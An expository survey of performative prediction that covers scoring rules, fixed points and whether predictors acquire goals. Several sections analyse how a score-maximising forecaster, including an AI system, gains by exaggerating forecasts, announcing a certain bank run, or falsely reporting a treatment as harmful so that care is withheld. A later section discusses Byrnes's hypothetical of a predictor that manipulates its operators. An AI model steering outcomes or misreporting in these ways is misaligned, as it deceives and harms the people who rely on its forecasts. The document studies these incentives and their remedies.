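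These theorems mostly assume that developers see how everyone reacts, but in practice they often see only a sample. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests an app on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users' reactions confirm the forecasts and the wider public's reactions contradict them. The paper's bounds on the error in the wider population loosen as more people change their behavior in response to the predictions, so a predictor that changes a population more can learn less reliably from it.

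### Forecasts that are right on average

The 1954 proof required a continuous response, and the retraining theorem required a weak one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped both requirements and proved that a forecaster can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, even if $f$ jumps and the forecaster doesn't know $f$. The result depends on defining accuracy as multicalibration.

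Let $x$ be what the forecaster knows about a case, $p$ the forecast and $y$ the outcome. The forecaster chooses a collection of tests $c(x,p)$, each of which gives weight to certain cases, such as patients over 65 with forecasts near 30 percent. The forecasts are accurate if, for every test in the collection,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \tau,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. If the only test gives every case the same weight, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is all that the 1954 papers asked for. A larger collection requires the forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups.

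The method treats reality as an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One procedure for this game, K29, adds up the past errors in similar cases with similar forecasts for each possible forecast $p$. A positive sum means those forecasts were too low on balance. The procedure publishes a value of $p$ at which the sum is zero, so that no outcome can add to an existing bias. If the sum is positive for every $p$, it publishes 1, and if the sum is negative for every $p$, it publishes 0. The final predictor picks at random among the versions that the procedure went through. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it.

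This largely answers the objection that the forecaster has to know $f$, at least for forecasts that a hospital or school makes thousands of times, but it helps less with a single election. The proof also assumes that the response to forecasts stays the same, although people who have read many wrong forecasts may stop believing them. It further assumes that forecasts can change outcomes but not the information $x$, so it doesn't cover loan applicants who change their finances to get a better score.

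A forecaster can handle a jump in risk by choosing at random between forecasts on either side of it. In Hudson's hospital, the predictor could give five of every seven patients a forecast of exactly 70 percent and the other two a forecast just above it. On average, 4.5 of the five die without extra care and 0.4 of the two die with it, for a total of 4.9 out of seven, or 70 percent. The forecasts are right on average, but each patient's real risk is either 90 or 20 percent. Only a test that treated 70 percent and 70.01 percent as very different forecasts would detect the discrepancy.

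Perdomo gives an example in which accurate forecasts are as uninformative as they could be. The chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50 percent. A predictor that switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average, but the event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25. A predictor that always forecasts 0 percent is wrong by one point, since the event happens 1 percent of the time, but its average squared error is only 0.01.

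Farina and Perdomo extended the result from single forecasts to whole models, including models that change the information $x$. They use regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of models minus that of the best single model on the same data, chosen afterwards. A method has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks toward zero. Many ordinary methods have this property under standard conditions, including forms of gradient descent and, for bowl-shaped losses, retraining on all past data.

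They proved that if developers pick at random among all the models such a method produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable for any response function. Each round's data are a fair sample of the outcomes under the model used in that round, so over many rounds the measured losses reflect the real ones. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on those data, which is what stability requires of a mixture. Using a mixture also avoids the difficulty that Anagnostides and colleagues found, because their result applies to finding a single stable model.

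Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used an example to show that retraining can fail. In it, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Retraining on all past outcomes, starting from a forecast of 0, produces forecasts of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half.

### Several correct forecasts

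A continuous self-defeating response has exactly one correct forecast, because a falling graph can cross the rising diagonal only once, but a self-fulfilling response can have several. Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers choosing a road might, and "trackers" if they do the same, as depositors in a bank run might. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not. The forecaster may not know what depositors would do without a forecast, but can correctly announce either that all of them will withdraw their money or that none will.

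Those two announcements are both correct, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Even when only one forecast is correct, a wrong one can lead to a better outcome. In the hospital that phases in extra care, about 70 percent of patients die after the correct forecast of 69.6 percent. If the hospital were given a forecast of 80 percent, 20 percent would die, and the forecast would be badly wrong.

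When feedback is weak enough for the convergence theorem to apply, there is only one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. With stronger feedback, the starting point can determine the outcome. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct, retraining ends at 10 percent if it starts from 59 and at 90 percent if it starts from 61. The predictor can help bring about one of these outcomes without having a goal, and its developers may never learn that the other was possible.

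## What accuracy scores reward when forecasts move outcomes

Retraining can settle on a correct forecast because it takes the latest data as given. A forecaster who knows the response function could instead choose the report that will score best after people react to it, and that report is usually not correct. A consultant whose fee depends on accuracy has a reason to choose that report, and so would an AI system that tried to maximize its score, though whether training produces such systems is a separate question.

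### The quadratic score

Let $p$ be a forecast that gives a probability $p_i$ to each of several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If outcome $i$ happens, the quadratic score is

$$S(p,i) = 2p_i - \|p\|^2,$$

where $\|p\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Higher scores are better. For example, a forecast of 80 percent rain and 20 percent dry has $\|p\|^2 = 0.68$. It scores $1.6 - 0.68 = 0.92$ if it rains and $0.4 - 0.68 = -0.28$ if it stays dry.

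With only two outcomes, $p$ can stand for the probability of one of them, such as rain. The quadratic score is then 1 minus twice the squared error. If the real probability is $q$, a report of $p$ has an expected score of

$$S(p,q) = 1 - 2(p-q)^2 - 2q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how wrong the forecast is. The term $q(1-q)$, the variance, measures how unpredictable the event is even for someone who knows its probability. It is highest when $q$ is 50 percent and zero when $q$ is 0 or 100 percent.

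If the target is causally isolated from the forecast, $q$ is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The report can then change only the error, which is smallest when the forecaster is honest. When the chance of rain is 30 percent, a forecast of 30 percent has an expected score of 0.58, and a forecast of 40 percent has an expected score of 0.56. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other forecast for every belief $q$, that is, if $S(q,q) > S(p,q)$ whenever $p \neq q$.

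If the forecast affects the outcome, $q$ becomes $f(p)$, so the variance also depends on the forecast. The forecaster can then improve its score by making the event more predictable.

### Exaggerating a 70 percent forecast

Suppose that

$$f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3\,(p - 0.7).$$

The only correct forecast is 70 percent, which has an expected score of 0.58. A forecast of 71 percent raises the real probability to 70.3 percent, so the forecast is wrong by 0.7 points. This adds 0.000049 to the squared error, but the variance of the outcome falls by about 0.0012, roughly 25 times as much. A small exaggeration therefore improves the expected score. To maximize it, the forecaster should keep exaggerating until any further increase would add as much to the squared error as it removes from the variance.

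| Forecast | Real probability | Error, squared | Variance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.580 |
| 75% | 71.5% | 0.0012 | 0.2038 | 0.590 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.0110 | 0.1900 | 0.598 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.0441 | 0.1659 | 0.580 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting 85 percent, despite knowing that the event will then have a 74.5 percent probability. Even a forecast of 100 percent scores as well as the honest one.

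If the response is self-defeating, the forecaster should understate the probability instead. With a slope of −0.3 and the same fixed point, the best report is 66.25 percent, and the event then has a probability of about 71.1 percent.

A report $p$ is performatively optimal if it maximizes $S(p, f(p))$, its expected score once its effect on the outcome is included. A performatively optimal model $\theta$ minimizes the performative risk $\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split into a learning term and a steering term. Suppose the current forecast is 70 percent, the event has a 70 percent probability under that forecast, and the loss is squared error. Switching to 85 percent raises the learning term from 0.21 to 0.2325, because 85 percent is a worse forecast of an event with a probability of 70 percent. But the switch also raises the event's probability to 74.5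 percent, which makes the steering term −0.0315 and brings the total down to 0.201.

The same split appears in the slope of the expected loss $L(p)$, which is

$$L'(p) = 2\,\big(p - f(p)\big) + f'(p)\,(1 - 2p).$$

The first term is the slope the loss would have if the outcome's probability did not change. The second comes from the forecast's effect on that probability. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that gradient descent on observed outcomes follows only the first term on average. Each step depends on how a different forecast would have scored on an outcome that has already happened, so the steps stop at a fixed point, where $p = f(p)$. A method that tries different forecasts and learns which ones score best would follow both terms and end at 85 percent.

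Developers who wanted the performative optimum would have to experiment in this way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that data from after one model's release generally do not show how another model would have performed if released instead.

### Announcing a certain bank run

A forecaster has more to gain when more than one forecast would be correct. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be correct, but the expected score is 0.82 for 10 or 90 percent and only 0.52 for 60 percent.

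None of these forecasts has the highest expected score. If the newspaper's AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6 percent and the expected score is 0.892. If it announces that there will certainly be no run, the probability is 8.1 percent and the expected score is 0.838. A forecaster that only maximized its expected score would therefore announce the run, raising the bank's chance of a run from 10 percent to 94.6 percent in order to increase its score by 0.072.

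Retraining, by contrast, ends at 10 or 90 percent, depending on the starting forecast, not the scores. Even if it started at 100 percent, it would fall back to 90, because runs would happen less often than forecast.

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the preference for predictable outcomes. Let $G(q) = S(q,q)$ be the expected score of an honest forecast when the real probability is $q$. If a forecaster always reports some fixed $p$, the expected score is a straight line in $q$, because it is an average of two scores weighted by $q$ and $1-q$. That line meets $G$ at $q = p$. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other, so $G$ lies above the line everywhere else. Because this holds for every $p$, $G$ is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward.

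The expected score of a correct forecast, plotted against the forecast probability, is bowl-shaped, so a correct forecast that lies between two other correct forecasts, such as 60 percent in the bank-run example, always scores worse than at least one of them. A symmetric rule, which treats the outcomes alike, favors the correct forecast furthest from 50 percent, while an asymmetric rule can favor one particular outcome.

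### How wrong the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal for every response function, even if there is only one correct forecast and the influence is weak enough for retraining to converge on it. To see why, suppose that $f(p) = p$, so every forecast comes true. Because $G$ is bowl-shaped, for any forecast $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 1, some other forecast $p'$ scores higher. If $f$ is then flattened very slightly around $p^*$, only $p^*$ is correct, but $p'$ is wrong by so little that it still scores higher.

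Nor is this a rare accident. If nature draws a smooth response function $F$ at random, the chance that any forecast strictly between certainty and impossibility is both correct and optimal is zero:

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } p \text{ has } F(p) = p \text{ and maximizes } S(p, F(p))\big) = 0.$$

The formula for $L'(p)$ shows the reason in the quadratic case. At an optimum strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the loss is zero, so

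$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

The left side can be zero only if the response function is level at that forecast or the forecast is exactly 50 percent. A random smooth curve has zero probability of meeting either condition at a fixed point. The theorem assumes that the random draw favors no value or slope, so it does not cover isolated targets, where $f$ is level everywhere. It also does not establish how large the error is, and the error could be too small to matter.

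A second theorem limits the size. Let $L_f$ be the steepest slope of the response function, $L_G$ the steepest slope of $G$, and $\gamma$ the least curvature of $G$. Then any optimal report satisfies

$$|p - f(p)| \le \frac{L_f L_G}{\gamma}.$$

For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the right side is half of $L_f$. A slope of 0.3 therefore allows an error of at most 15 points, compared with 10.5 in the example above. The error reaches this limit if the only correct forecast is about 79 percent, because the best report is then 100 percent and the event has a probability of 85 percent.

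The limit on the error is lower, about 0.22 times the slope, for the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. This score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that was certain and wrong, so a forecaster would not announce that a run is certain if there were any chance that the bank would escape one.

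A report can be nearly accurate and still be far from the correct forecast. If the influence is weaker than one for one, so that $L_f < 1$, the distance from the report to the only fixed point is at most the error divided by $1 - L_f$. In the first example, the distance equals this bound, since 10.5 points divided by 0.7 is 15 points, the distance from 70 to 85 percent. As $L_f$ approaches 1, the bound grows so large that a small error no longer shows that the report is close to the fixed point.

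Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function in which the event's probability rises with the forecast, at a slope of 0.97, until it levels off at 80 percent. The only correct forecast is 80 percent, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.68. If the forecaster instead announces that the event is impossible, its probability falls to 2.4 percent and the expected score rises to 0.952. Someone who checked only whether events happened about as often as forecast would find an error of 2.4 points and miss that the forecaster had lowered the probability by nearly 78 points.

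To see how large errors are with more outcomes, the same researchers generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the outcome probabilities that would result if the forecaster announced it with certainty. Less certain forecasts produced an average of these probabilities, weighted by the forecast. For each function, they computed the forecast with the best quadratic score, dropping 52 cases where this took more than two minutes.

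In the remaining 948 cases, the mean distance between the best report and the real probabilities was 0.100 (median 0.076). Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.1. The reports were further from the correct forecasts, by 0.152 on average. The error correlated with how much influence the forecast had (0.31), and more strongly with how far the correct forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41).

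These figures come from made-up worlds where a forecast can strongly influence the outcome. In a real election, where a poll may move the result by a point or two, the errors could be much smaller.

### A better rule for yes-or-no questions

With two outcomes, a suitable rule can bring the best report as close to the truth as its designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose honest-score curve is exponential:

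$$G(p) = \tfrac{1}{K}\,e^{Kp}.$$

When $K$ is large, the penalty for a small error grows quickly compared with the gain from moving the outcome, and an optimal report's error is at most $L_f/K$. To keep errors within one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.3, a designer would set $K = 30$. In the first example, the best report would then be about 71.4 percent instead of 85, and the event's probability would be about 70.4 percent.

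However, the penalties become very uneven. With $K = 30$, a small misreport is penalized over three million times as heavily when the real probability is 75 percent as when it is 25 percent. A human forecaster might lose millions of dollars in the first case and less than a dollar in the second. An AI system trained on this score would have almost no incentive to get low probabilities right. Another rule would not help, because the researchers proved that the unevenness of any rule with this guarantee grows exponentially, both as the permitted error shrinks and as the influence grows.

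The exponential rule also rewards some correct forecasts more than others. If $p$ is the probability of a bank run, the rule rewards a correct forecast of 90 percent more than a correct forecast of 10 percent. A designer could reverse this by scoring the probability of no run instead, but couldn't make the forecaster indifferent between the two outcomes.

For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts lie on a line, and a designer can heavily penalize every move away from the truth. With three, they fill a triangle crossed by contour lines along which $G$ is constant. The proof uses a response function under which misreporting along a contour shifts the real probabilities toward higher values of $G$, where forecasts score better. For any $G$, the forecaster can find somewhere to improve its score this way.

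When the influence is weak, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times $L_f$. The proof gives a constant of only about 0.013, so the theorem still allows rules whose errors are small in practice.

### Conditional forecasts

In Hudson's intensive-care example, a forecast death risk above 70 percent triggers extra care, and the death rate without that care is 90 percent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, because it is the closest the forecaster can get to 90 percent without triggering the care. It is also among the worst forecasts for the patients, because it leaves them untreated.

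The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts: the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it. 20 percent of treated patients and 90 percent of untreated patients will die whatever the forecaster says. Each conditional forecast has an isolated target, because the forecast affects survival only by changing the treatment, and the condition holds the treatment fixed.

Conditioning a forecast on the response to it can also make a correct forecast possible where none existed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any single probability is therefore wrong,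 because a forecast above one half prevents the outbreak and a lower one lets it happen. A correct conditional forecast gives the outbreak a probability of one without distancing and zero with it.

They proved that if we know only which quantities can affect which, we can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only when the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. In the hospital, an alarming forecast might also make nurses check a patient more often, whatever the official treatment. Hidden factors can also cause trouble, because if doctors combine the forecast with signs only they can see, changing the forecast changes which patients get the care, and so changes the death rate among the treated.

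A condition can also be too coarse. Hudson describes a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true.

Even when the conditions are precise enough, the forecaster can gain by influencing the decision, because the hospital can score only the forecast for the action it takes. An honest forecaster would report a 20 percent risk of death with extra care and 90 percent without it. The hospital would give the care, and the forecaster's expected score would be 0.68. If the forecaster instead reports 95 percent with extra care, the care seems harmful and the hospital withholds it. Then 90 percent of the patients die, matching the forecast for no extra care, and the forecaster scores 0.82. The hospital has no outcomes to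 check the false forecast against, because nobody received the care.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In their example, a decision maker chooses between an action that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision maker chooses the worse one, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster, no symmetric scoring rule guarantees that the decision maker will take their preferred action.

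Boeken and colleagues extended the negative result to more general ways of reacting to a forecast. Under ordinary proper scoring rules, the forecast that scores best may be dishonest even about the action actually taken. This happens if honest forecasts lead to an action whose outcome is hard to predict, while false ones lead to an action with an easily predicted outcome.

One remedy is to choose actions partly at random. Suppose the decision maker takes action $a$ with probability $P(a)$, and divides the score for that action by $P(a)$. If $S_a$ is the expected ordinary score for the forecast about action $a$, the expected total is

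$$\sum_a P(a)\,\frac{S_a}{P(a)} = \sum_a S_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. But the decision maker must be willing to take every action sometimes, including the worst. A hospital could not withhold a life-saving treatment from one patient in a hundred so that its forecaster reports honestly. Withholding it less often would do less harm, but Hudson notes that training would then take far more data.

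The decision maker could also pay the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is. The forecaster then wants the same action as the decision maker, but any false forecast that leads to that action earns the forecaster as much as the truth. Boeken and colleagues solve this by adding a proper score to the payment, which is too small to make a worse action worthwhile for the forecaster. Both schemes require the decision maker to state how good every outcome would be, which is manageable for a hospital counting deaths but much harder for an AI system that advises on everything.

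A further possibility is to score only the error and leave out the variance. This requires several outcomes that follow from the same forecast. If a forecaster gives $n$ similar patients a probability $p$ of death and a share $\hat p$ of them die, Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared error as

$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The subtraction corrects for luck in a small sample, and on average the result is exactly $(p - f(p))^2$. This also works for unconditional forecasts. In the first example, the expected penalty would be zero for a forecast of 70 percent and about 0.011 for 85 percent. In the bank-run example, all three correct forecasts would score equally well, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer a run.

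The method can't score a forecast of a single election, and it removes a useful incentive along with the harmful one. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who said 30 percent every day would have no error under this method. The ordinary quadratic score rewards a forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones, because their forecasts leave less variance unexplained.

### Forecasters in competition

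Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and pay each one for being more accurate than the others. If the decision maker takes action $a$, whose outcomes have real probabilities $q_a$, forecaster $i$ expects

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a),$$

where $s$ is a symmetric, strictly proper score and $n$ is the number of forecasters. The scores always add up to zero. For two forecasters and the quadratic score, forecaster 1 expects

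$$S_1 = 2(p_{2,a} - q_a)^2 - 2(p_{1,a} - q_a)^2.$$

An easily predicted outcome helps both forecasters equally, so the variance disappears and neither can gain by steering the decision toward such an outcome. Unlike the estimate from repeated outcomes, this method works for an event that happens only once.

The decision maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement between forecasters. In Hudson's main result, the decision maker considers only the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters in the hospital falsely report 95 percent with extra care and truthfully report 90 percent without it. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. But each forecaster has a reason to switch to the truth, which is 20 percent with care. The hospital would then give the care, and the honest forecaster would expect to gain 1.125 at the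 other's expense.

Exaggerating the benefits of a bad action doesn't improve a forecaster's score either. If the decision maker takes that action, the forecaster's error raises the score of a rival who forecast the outcome honestly.

An equilibrium is a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for other actions may still be somewhat wrong, though a rival may be able to exploit a very large error. Hudson also proved that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this result. Ordinary training for accuracy is therefore unlikely to produce the same incentive.

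A decision maker with more than one forecaster can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing at random among only the actions they find acceptable. With a single forecaster, they would have to include disastrous actions too. A large number of options is manageable because the decision maker can repeatedly divide them in half and ask which half contains the best one, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

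The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the real probabilities. Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the probabilities. A simulated decision maker was more likely to take actions with more favorable forecasts. To make steering as likely as possible, Hudson let the training program calculate how each forecast would affect the decision and adjust the model to exploit that effect.

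Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker did better. This happened whether a model competed with an exact copy of itself or with a version that made slightly different forecasts because parts of its network were randomly switched off.

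In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions removed the steering faster and more completely than preventing the training program from using the forecast's effect on the decision. Competition with an exact copy worked about as well as that simpler change.

Hudson has not tested the method on real data, and all the forecasters in the simulation had the same information about each case. The equilibrium result also relies on each forecaster treating the others' reports as fixed. If two copies of an AI system chose their answers on the basis that they would always match, the score would give them no reason to be honest, because both would score zero whatever they said. Training can still push such copies toward honesty, as it did in the simulation, because it adjusts one copy's forecast while holding the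 other's fixed.

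## Whether a predictor acquires a goal when it can affect its target

An accuracy score can favor an exaggerated forecast, but this matters only if the score affects how the predictor behaves. A forecast may start a bank run without the training program receiving any data about the run. The issue does not arise with weather models, because their forecasts have no effect on the weather that training could use.

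### Influence and the training signal

Whether a predictor can affect its target is one matter, and whether its training signal registers the effect is another. They combine as follows.

| | Training signal does not register the effect | Training signal registers the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs cannot affect the target** | A weather model trained on past weather | No examples, since there is no effect to register |
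| **Outputs can affect the target** | A share-price model trained on old prices, whose forecasts a newspaper then publishes | A video recommender trained on clicks on the videos it recommended |

The existence-proof argument relies on predictors like the weather model. A safe general-purpose predictor would be more like the share-price model, because people would act on its forecasts even though its developers could keep its influence out of its training.

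Developers can easily think a target is isolated when it isn't. Steven Byrnes, in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, imagines a system that learns by filling in blanks in text. Researchers ask it to complete a sentence that names a promising material for solar cells, then train it further on journal articles about whatever material it names. The answer cannot change the articles, which already exist, but it determines which ones the system must predict next, and some are easier to predict than others.

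### A causal test for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to look for goals by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently.

One of their examples is a mouse standing on ice between two squares, with cheese usually in the right-hand one. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it does best to head right. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three-quarters of the time, a mouse that has learned this will head left to end up on the right. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces a particular result, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

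Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the system includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat behaves as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The training process adapts to the effects of the actions, but the finished model generally does not, because its parameters are frozen.

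Under a literal reading of the test, the training of almost any predictor counts as an agent, because rewarding inaccurate forecasts would produce an inaccurate model. Kenton and colleagues classify a "critic", a component that only predicts rewards, as a decision maker whose objective is accuracy. That objective is harmless if the predictor can pursue it only by learning. To detect steering, an experimenter has to keep the scoring fixed and change how the forecast affects the outcome.

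Even then, a different forecast does not prove that the predictor is steering. If the change alters the correct forecast, a predictor that merely learns the new answer will also change its forecast. The experimenter therefore has to keep the correct forecast fixed, for example by returning to the event whose probability is 70 percent when the forecast is 70 percent and varying only the slope of the response function.

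| Slope of the response function | Correct forecast | Forecast with the best expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 70% | 66.25% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% |

A predictor that reports 66.25, 70 and 85 percent in the three cases is steering toward a better score, while one that reports 70 percent in all three is not, though it may be steering toward something else.

When the slope is zero, the two predictors give the same forecast. This is the only case a weather service encounters, so a century of accurate forecasts would not show whether a weather model would start to exaggerate if exaggerating improved its score. But the model's training process has no goal of influencing the weather, because training on older records would produce exactly the same model even if rain forecasts began to cause rain.

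The same is true of the share-price model's training, since what readers later do with the forecasts can't change the old prices. The finished model is harder to judge. Its parameters are frozen, but if it takes the day's news as input, that news may report that a paper prints its forecasts and that investors follow them. An experimenter could run the test by changing the news to describe a strong or a weak reaction among readers, then checking whether the forecasts shift toward those that would score better.

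The recommender's training does adapt to the effects of its outputs, but fitting the latest clicks still leads to the correct forecast in each row of the table. Releasing several versions and keeping the most successful instead favors the forecast that scores best.

Archived data can also contain information about effects. Kenton and colleagues examined an earlier proposal to stop recommenders from pushing viewers toward extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. Under the proposal, developers would train the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the viewer instead of on real clicks. But if they build that model from past clicks, it reflects how earlier recommendations changed people. If people had reacted differently, the predicted clicks would differ, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, this recommender influences viewers in a goal-directed way,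 even though it never learns from the effects of its own recommendations.

Old share prices also reflect how investors reacted to the forecasts of the time, so the share-price model can learn these reactions. But developers train that model only to match the recorded prices, whereas they train the recommender to choose whatever maximizes predicted clicks.

### Training toward what happened

Much of the debate about predictors and goals goes back to a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A company builds a machine that answers questions about the future, and its staff argue about what the machine will do once people act on the answers. An intern thinks it will have to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. A mathematician replies that training only makes the machine's answers more like what has already happened, so its answers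 could cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling one. Demski later said the ending was partly meant to show that none of the characters was right.

The mathematician is right about ordinary gradient descent, which takes each recorded outcome as given and so can settle only at a fixed point. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the gradient calculation ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. The result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error, because if the program treats the outcome's probability as fixed at $q$, the best forecast is $q$.

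This kind of training therefore corrects exaggeration. Suppose a model reports 85 percent in the example with a slope of 0.3. The event then happens 74.5 percent of the time, and training lowers the forecast until it reaches 70 percent. A model trained on archived data and then frozen would never receive this correction. Keeping the consequences of forecasts out of training removes a possible reward for steering, but with ordinary gradient descent it also removes the penalty for exaggerating.

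As with retraining, strong reactions to the forecasts can keep them swinging, and their starting point can determine which fixed point they reach. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that training would similarly lead a language model to the first fixed point it fell into instead of the one with the lowest error.

The same commenter used the argument against a more devious form of steering. Byrnes had imagined a system that comes to believe that if it outputs a plea for help from inside a computer chip, its operators will feed it only zeros, which are easy to predict. But the plea is a poor prediction of the text that comes next, so training makes the system less likely to output it, however easy the later data would be to predict.

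This reply assumes that the model weighs only the accuracy of its current prediction, a property researchers call myopia. Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that many ways of training an oracle produce myopia by default, but they know of no way to make myopia more likely. A myopic predictor could still choose among the fixed points for a single question.

### Four routes to steering

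If ordinary gradient descent does not reward steering, a predictor would have to pick it up in some other way. Hudson lists four.

1. The model searches through possible forecasts and outputs the one with the highest expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to during training.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models. Examples are population-based training, which copies the best performers in a group of models, and competition between companies.
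3. The model learns from historical data alone and then generalizes in an unintended way when its forecasts start to have effects.
4. Developers build powerful models with a method that does not rely on gradients at all.

Selection is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose two companies serve separate groups of customers, and each forecasts many events like the one in the table with a slope of 0.3. One always reports 70 percent and the other always reports 85 percent. Their average squared errors will be 0.210 and 0.201, so customers who choose by past accuracy will eventually prefer the company that exaggerates, even if nobody there knows why its record is better.

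But a difference this small is hard to distinguish from luck. Each company would need to make about 6,000 forecasts before the expected gap between their records was twice its standard error. An election forecaster will never make that many, while a large video service makes more than that every second. Selection for weak steering is therefore much more plausible for recommenders than for predictors of rare events, unless a single forecast has a very large effect.

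Selection can also favor a less predictable world. In Demski's story, an economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A trader could pay 1 cent for a contract that pays a dollar if an unlikely merger goes ahead, and then arrange the merger. The trader would make 99 cents because the others thought the merger unlikely. If developers reward parts of a predictor for improving on the other parts' forecasts, they may also reward them for causing events that the other parts didn't expect.

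Whether a predictor acquires a goal can depend more on how it receives data than on what developers call its training. In a comment on John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a reply to Demski's story, Lukas Finnveden accepted that a predictor trained on a fixed set of records and then frozen probably wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts. He expected a different result if developers released each prediction, waited, and scored it on what happened next, at least if the training worked by trial and error. Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind.

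They agreed that their dispute was mostly about two different kinds of training. Finnveden added that developers might believe they were training an ordinary predictor when they were doing something closer to reinforcement learning. Even in this situation, gradient descent that treats each outcome as given rewards only learning, so the warning applies mainly to methods that compare the results of different forecasts.

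### Whether a predictor needs a model of itself

A model that searches for high scores could steer what it predicts as soon as its forecasts have effects, but only if the search takes those effects into account. Maxwell thought the search would ignore them by default. He called current machine-learning systems "dualists", meaning they treat data about themselves like data about anything else. A predictor might represent a machine on somebody's desk that makes accurate predictions, without connecting that machine to the answer the predictor is computing.

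Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a predictor will learn to model its own behavior if the training data contain enough about it. It will then hold the same information in both the machinery that makes its predictions and its representation of the world. Using the same machinery for both would make the model simpler, and training tends to favor simpler models, so Hubinger expected the two to merge.

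Maxwell replied that a system doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people have brains but have to study neuroscience to understand them. Hubinger answered that people have good models of themselves even without understanding their brains.

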